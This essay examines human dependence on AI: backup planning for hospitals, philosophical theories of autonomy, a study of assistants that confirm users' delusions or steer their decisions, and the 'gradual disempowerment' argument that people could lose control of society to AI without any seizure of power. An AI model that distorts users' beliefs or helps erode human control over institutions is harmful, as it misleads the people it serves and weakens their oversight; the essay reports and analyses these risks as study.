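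A copy of an AI model is only useful if there are spare chips to run it on. If three AI companies of equal size each use 80% of their chips and one company's data centres fail, the other two can take on only half of its customers' work, even if they have a copy of its model. Copies also share any flaw in the original, and a government order can cover all of them at once, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Because companies keep the files of their most capable models to themselves, a hospital that relies on one can't store a copy for emergencies.

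Even so, these problems are easier to solve than a blackout. Depending on AI would become worse than depending on electricity if people used AI to repair everything else and kept no other way of doing those repairs. The technology doesn't require this, but people will be tempted to do it to save money on staff and backups.

### A black start for AI

A hospital that uses AI to read scans and summarise patients' records needs a fallback that doesn't depend on whatever has failed, just as a hydroelectric station used in a black start doesn't need power from the grid. The hospital could keep a smaller model on its own computers, connect them to its emergency generator, and let staff start the model without the internet or the provider's login page. Notebookcheck recommends local models over a second subscription for this reason. Kaminov also wants institutions to keep their data in a form that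 they can move to another provider. The hospital could then turn to another company, much as Spain can draw power from France and Morocco, provided that company doesn't use the same data centre as the first.

People would have to do whatever the small model can't. The hospital would need enough doctors who still read scans themselves, and a list of which scans to read first, just as grid operators plan which customers to reconnect first. It would also need written procedures that staff can follow without asking an AI to explain them.

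Finally, the hospital would have to rehearse for an AI failure. Kaminov proposes that hospitals, utilities and governments regularly work without their best AI tools, and asks whether they could carry on safely for a week, a month or a year. A hospital might manage for a week by postponing routine scans and asking staff to work overtime. Within a month it would probably have to find more doctors, and lasting a year would depend on whether anyone could still train them.

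Volunteers won't be enough for such an exercise. METR's programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and the Korean student would have avoided the study in a week when she had to code. If doctors could choose which scans to do by hand, they would probably choose the ones they already found easy. The hospital should choose the day and the scans itself, and have someone check afterwards what the doctors missed.

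## Whether people who depend on AI still govern their own lives

A backup protects people against losing their AI, but it doesn't help someone who lets a perfectly reliable AI run her life. Green believes that people who hand over their reasoning and judgement also give up freedom, however well the AI works. Whether he is right depends on what autonomy requires, which philosophers disagree about.

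Two imaginary people, Ben and Anna, make the accounts easier to compare. Ben can't cook without a stove, and Anna can't weigh a decision without an AI assistant. She has asked it whether to take a job in another city and whether to forgive her brother, and she puts such questions off during outages.

### Endorsing one's own motives

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates the craving and wishes it wouldn't move him to act, while the other is happy to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the unhappy addict takes the drug against his will and the happy one takes it freely, although neither could have stopped.

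Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. He added that this reflection must be free from corruption by others, such as manipulation. But he thought autonomous people could let others make some decisions for them. Someone who wants the discipline of a monastery can choose to live under it and remain autonomous.

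Ben easily meets these conditions. Owning a stove may have given him a taste for fried food, but he can still ask himself whether he wants to be someone who eats it. If the stove breaks, he will be hungry, but he will be as autonomous as before.

Anna could resemble either the monk or the unhappy addict, no matter how often she asks the assistant for help. She resembles the monk if she has thought it over and is glad to decide things with the assistant's help, but she is closer to the addict if she hates needing it and keeps asking anyway.

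Thinking over one's reliance on an assistant is itself a way of weighing a decision, so a person may use the assistant for that too. Suppose Anna asks her assistant whether she relies on it too much, and it reassures her that she doesn't. She now endorses her reliance, but only because of the assistant's answer. Dworkin's condition about manipulation may not rule this out, since the assistant could have answered honestly.

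The monk is better off because he could think about monastic life before he entered it, and Catholic orders make newcomers wait years before taking permanent vows. Anna might also have endorsed her way of life in advance, if she could once decide things alone. Someone who had an assistant from early childhood might never have had that chance.

### Dependence that makes autonomy possible

Frankfurt and Dworkin focused mainly on how a person's motives fit together. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, also considers that person's relationships. People learn from parents, teachers and friends how to make plans and trust their own judgement, and a bad relationship can destroy that trust.

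Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar case in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He complained that moral philosophers usually wrote as though everyone were a healthy adult, when all people begin as helpless infants and most will be ill or disabled at some point. The people who care for a child teach her to step back from what she wants and ask whether it would be good for her. MacIntyre called someone who has learned this an independent practical reasoner, but he thought even she needs friends to point out her mistakes.

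On this account, Anna's need for help doesn't show that she lacks autonomy. A man with an intellectual disability, for example, might be unable to weigh a decision alone but able to do so with his sister. She explains the options, asks what he cares about and leaves the choice to him. Lawyers call this supported decision-making, and the UN convention on disability rights requires states to give people access to such support. He has more control over his life than he would under a guardian who decided for him.

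An AI assistant could support him in much the same way. Some of the people who rely most on AI may be in his position, since Sharma and colleagues describe users who say they can't keep their thoughts in order alone.

The kind of help Anna gets therefore matters a great deal. An assistant that asks what she would miss about her present city is acting like the sister, while one that just tells her to take the job is acting more like the guardian. But MacIntyre also valued communities as networks in which people who have received care go on to give it. Even the better kind of assistant needs no care from Anna, and friends she no longer asks for advice may stop asking for hers.

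Relational accounts can be hard to apply, because a controlling husband may believe he is only helping his wife decide. One sign of his control is that she can't safely disagree with him. Anna can ignore her assistant without fear, but that freedom is little use to her if she never forms an opinion that differs from its advice.

### Intellectual self-direction

In Letter 27, written to his friend Lucilius in the first century AD, the Roman philosopher Seneca describes Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man who tried to delegate his own education. Seneca says Sabinus had such a bad memory that he forgot the names of Ulysses and Achilles. He wanted to seem learned, so he bought one slave who knew Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and nine more for the lyric poets. Each slave cost him 100,000 sesterces.

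Sabinus kept the slaves at the foot of his couch during dinner and asked them for verses to recite, but he often broke off in the middle of a word. He still believed that "what any member of his household knew, he himself knew also." A hanger-on named Satellius suggested that he take up wrestling. When Sabinus protested that he was barely alive, Satellius told him to consider how many healthy slaves he had.

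A slave could win a wrestling match for Sabinus but couldn't make him fit. Seneca accepted that people can get help with some kinds of study, but he thought they had to become wise through their own effort, because nobody can "borrow or buy a sound mind".

By the conditions for an extended mind, Sabinus was nearly right to count what his slaves knew as his own knowledge. They were always at hand, and he trusted what they told him. But he probably couldn't have noticed if one of them had invented a verse.

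*Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* (Carter, 2017) centers on that weakness. The philosopher J. Adam Carter thinks people should rely on others and on technology, but not so much that they lose their intellectual self-direction, meaning control over what they inquire into and how they form beliefs. He wanted to know which cognitive enhancements, the drugs and devices that improve a healthy person's thinking, take away that control.

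Carter argues that whether a drug or device threatens its user's self-direction depends less on its purpose than on whether it has become a proper part of her thinking. Modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment that also helps healthy people concentrate, seems a greater threat than donepezil, which slows the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. But Carter points out that treatments can do harm too. Xanax, a treatment for anxiety, can cause memory loss, and people with memory loss often deny it. To be a proper part of its user's thinking, a drug or device must be readily available and trusted by default, like a part of an extended mind. She must also appreciate that it is reliable, and her reasons for thinking so can't all come from the drug or device itself.

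Carter illustrates this last condition with Mr Truetemp, a character invented by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Mr Truetemp has a thermometer in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. He can't take credit for these beliefs because he doesn't know they come from a thermometer. He could take credit for them if he found out about the thermometer and saw that it was reliable.

People can also fail to meet this condition with a device they know about. Carter discusses a story by the philosopher Michael Lynch, in which people have had the internet connected to their brains for generations and have let their other ways of finding things out decay. They can check whether the implant is reliable only by consulting it. Carter compares this to trusting a law book because the book says its laws are valid. If people kept other ways of checking the implant, they could use it just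 as much and still direct their own thinking.

A traveller who chooses an activity from an app's list may think her choice reflects only her own taste. Once she knows how the list steers her, she can correct for it.

Ben passes Carter's test easily, because he can see whether the stove is lit and taste whether the food is done. Anna fails it if she can no longer tell good advice from bad, because she then has to rely on the assistant to judge its own advice. She could pass without giving up the assistant by sometimes making up her mind before asking, comparing its advice with a friend's, and looking back a year later at how things turned out.

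Carter thinks it may be enough to know roughly what something is reliable at. Anna might learn that her assistant is good at listing the costs of a move and bad at guessing how her brother will react. She will learn this slowly, though, because she has the same problem as the parent choosing a school.

This test is about how people form beliefs, so passing it doesn't guarantee that someone governs her whole life. Carter allows that moral or political autonomy may require something else. Anna could have excellent evidence that her assistant gives good advice and still become what Ferdman calls a plan-follower.

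In 2018 Carter made a more positive case, based on a "freedom to achieve". If intellectual autonomy were only freedom from outside influence, a historian could gain more of it by refusing to use catalogues, translations or her colleagues' advice, but she would discover very little. A freedom to achieve gives her a reason to use all of them. It still doesn't make Sabinus a scholar for repeating lines that someone had just whispered to him.

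In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy make the stronger claim that intellectual autonomy worth having *requires* dependence on other people and on tools. They argue that people manage their beliefs and attention through collaboration, trust and each other's influence. This is a good argument against the view that Anna should consult nobody, but it doesn't show that her present reliance is healthy. Even if everyone needs some dependence, she could still have too much.

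### Whether AI changes people's judgements

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having one's own values and motives, and agency means being able to act on them. Both rest on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-control. A broken stove limits what a person can do, but an AI assistant could also affect their motives and competence.

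One experiment suggests that AI can change what people think. Writing with a chatbot's help shifted both the opinions participants expressed and the opinions they held towards those the chatbot suggested. Unlike a stove or a calculator, a newspaper can also change people's opinions, but it doesn't usually help its readers write down what they believe.

People also let AI's mistakes stand. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. However, researchers had already found this tendency, called automation bias, in people using older automatic systems in aviation. A separate study of 666 people linked heavier use of AI to lower scores for critical thinking. But its participants rated themselves, and people who dislike hard thinking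 may simply use AI more.

Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who use AI, few long-term studies and little access to real conversations with AI. Anthropic has such conversations, and Sharma and colleagues used them to look for people losing control of their own lives. They define someone as disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values.

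Losing a skill counts as disempowering someone only if she needs it for one of these things. So forgetting how to cook over a fire hasn't disempowered Ben. Anna may be fine too, because deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself on this definition. For example, a patient who follows a good doctor's advice usually gets what she wants.

The researchers had Claude rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their *potential* to disempower the user. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

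| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs of severe dependence appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Mild potential for distortion was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

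These figures are rates per conversation, not per person. If the severe cases involving beliefs were spread evenly, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 21% chance of at least one. The cases are probably concentrated among a small number of users, so far fewer people would be affected, some of them repeatedly. The study couldn't measure this because it looked at each conversation separately.

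It also found some evidence of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some of them ended relationships or confronted people as a result. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and regretting it immediately. It found no such cases for value judgements. These are probably undercounts, because people who regret taking an assistant's advice may never go back and tell it.

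Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but they are less precise than that figure suggests because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). Someone who answered "mild" every time would be within one level on everything except the severe cases.

Most of these users asked Claude what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer, so they weren't manipulated in any ordinary sense. They also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, but stayed high among people who had adopted false beliefs. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence of the endorsement Frankfurt and Dworkin had in mind, since some users withdrew it once they saw the results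 and others approved only because they were mistaken about the facts.

This is awkward for companies that train assistants on what people like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict people's preferences, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. So this kind of training may not make the problem worse, but it seems unlikely to fix it.

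### The price of refusing

If depending on AI puts people's autonomy at risk, they could refuse to depend on it, but in medicine refusing may already leave them much worse off. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who had reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

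In practice, a generalist could refer a difficult patient to a specialist, so the first gap probably overstates what a patient would lose by avoiding AI. But if the second gap held in real emergency departments, refusing AI would mean 33 more wrong diagnoses per 100 cases like these.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think refusing to hand over control to AI becomes irrational or even unethical once it can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer.

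This argument is convincing about diagnosis. A doctor who works with an AI that diagnoses much better than she does depends on it from the start, even if she loses no skill. She can avoid that only by refusing the help. But she can try to keep her skill, for instance by writing down her own diagnosis before she looks at the AI's. This takes a few minutes and doesn't lead to more wrong diagnoses, as long as she is willing to change her mind.

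The patient doesn't give up control of her life by accepting the AI's diagnosis either. By Sharma's definition she gains some, because being wrong about her illness would make it harder for her to run her life. She still has to choose what to do about the illness. Whether six months of harsh treatment are worth an even chance of living another two years depends on what she wants to do with the time, and an AI's accuracy at diagnosis is no evidence that it knows what she wants.

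As far as anyone can tell, people lose least by refusing AI in decisions like Anna's about her brother. No study could show that AI gets such decisions right 83% of the time, because there is no agreed right answer to compare its answer with. An assistant might still help her notice something she had overlooked, so she would lose something by never asking, but nobody has shown that she would be better off letting it decide.

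### Gradual disempowerment

A society can also govern itself well or badly, and it might lose control even if each of its members made sensible choices. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In outline, their argument is:

1. Governments, companies and culture serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
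2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people in these roles, competition pushes institutions to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. A company with no workers to satisfy, for example, can still press for laws that suit it.
5. People could therefore lose control of their society without any AI seizing power.

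In Emerson's terms, people have power over institutions because the institutions depend on them. If AI ends that dependence, people lose that power even if they keep the same formal rights.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could begin before AI replaces anyone. People who work with AI may produce more than people who work alone. If they let the AI shape what they produce, a growing amount of important work could reflect values that aren't theirs.

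A critic could reply that people don't need to be useful to have power. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Voters can also restrain the competition in step 2. Many countries still use juries, although judges alone would be quicker and cheaper, because their citizens think ordinary people should have a say in criminal trials.

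This shows that people can lose economic importance without losing power straight away. But votes matter only as long as officials respect the result, and so far a leader who ignored an election has needed clerks, police and soldiers to go along with it. If AI did those jobs, he might need only the cooperation of the people who controlled the AI. The pensioners' example can't show what would happen then, because other people still run and defend the countries they live in.

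Votes would also mean less if many voters were like Anna. Elections could be regular and honestly counted while a few assistants told most voters which candidate suited their interests. But an assistant that explained a complicated bill might make someone a better citizen. As with Anna's private decisions, much would depend on whether people could check the explanation another way.

### The dispute of November 2026

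Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about a loss of control that nobody chooses. In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued about whether to hand over decisions to AI on purpose. Mills reported that some people at Anthropic believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

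Amodei's critics could cite some of his own statements. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their own judgment of what to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

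On 25 November, Anthropic's CEO replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, explains that the CEO distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable. The CEO also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

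Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

His distinction reconciles most of what he has said. Letting AI drive a car or read a scan doesn't put it in government. The economy he describes in his essay is harder to reconcile, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

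Many other technical jobs are also acts of government, such as setting interest rates, which affects everyone with a mortgage, or deciding which prisoners to release early. Amodei recognises one such case, since he wants people to supervise AI closely when it helps to build its successors. Anthropic already faces this issue, as Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times.

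It may therefore be more useful to ask whether citizens could take a decision back than whether the decision counts as a task. A parliament can let a central bank set interest rates and still govern the country, because it can change the bank's instructions or replace its governor. It could also let an AI set them and still govern, provided enough people still understood interest rates and could tell when to step in.
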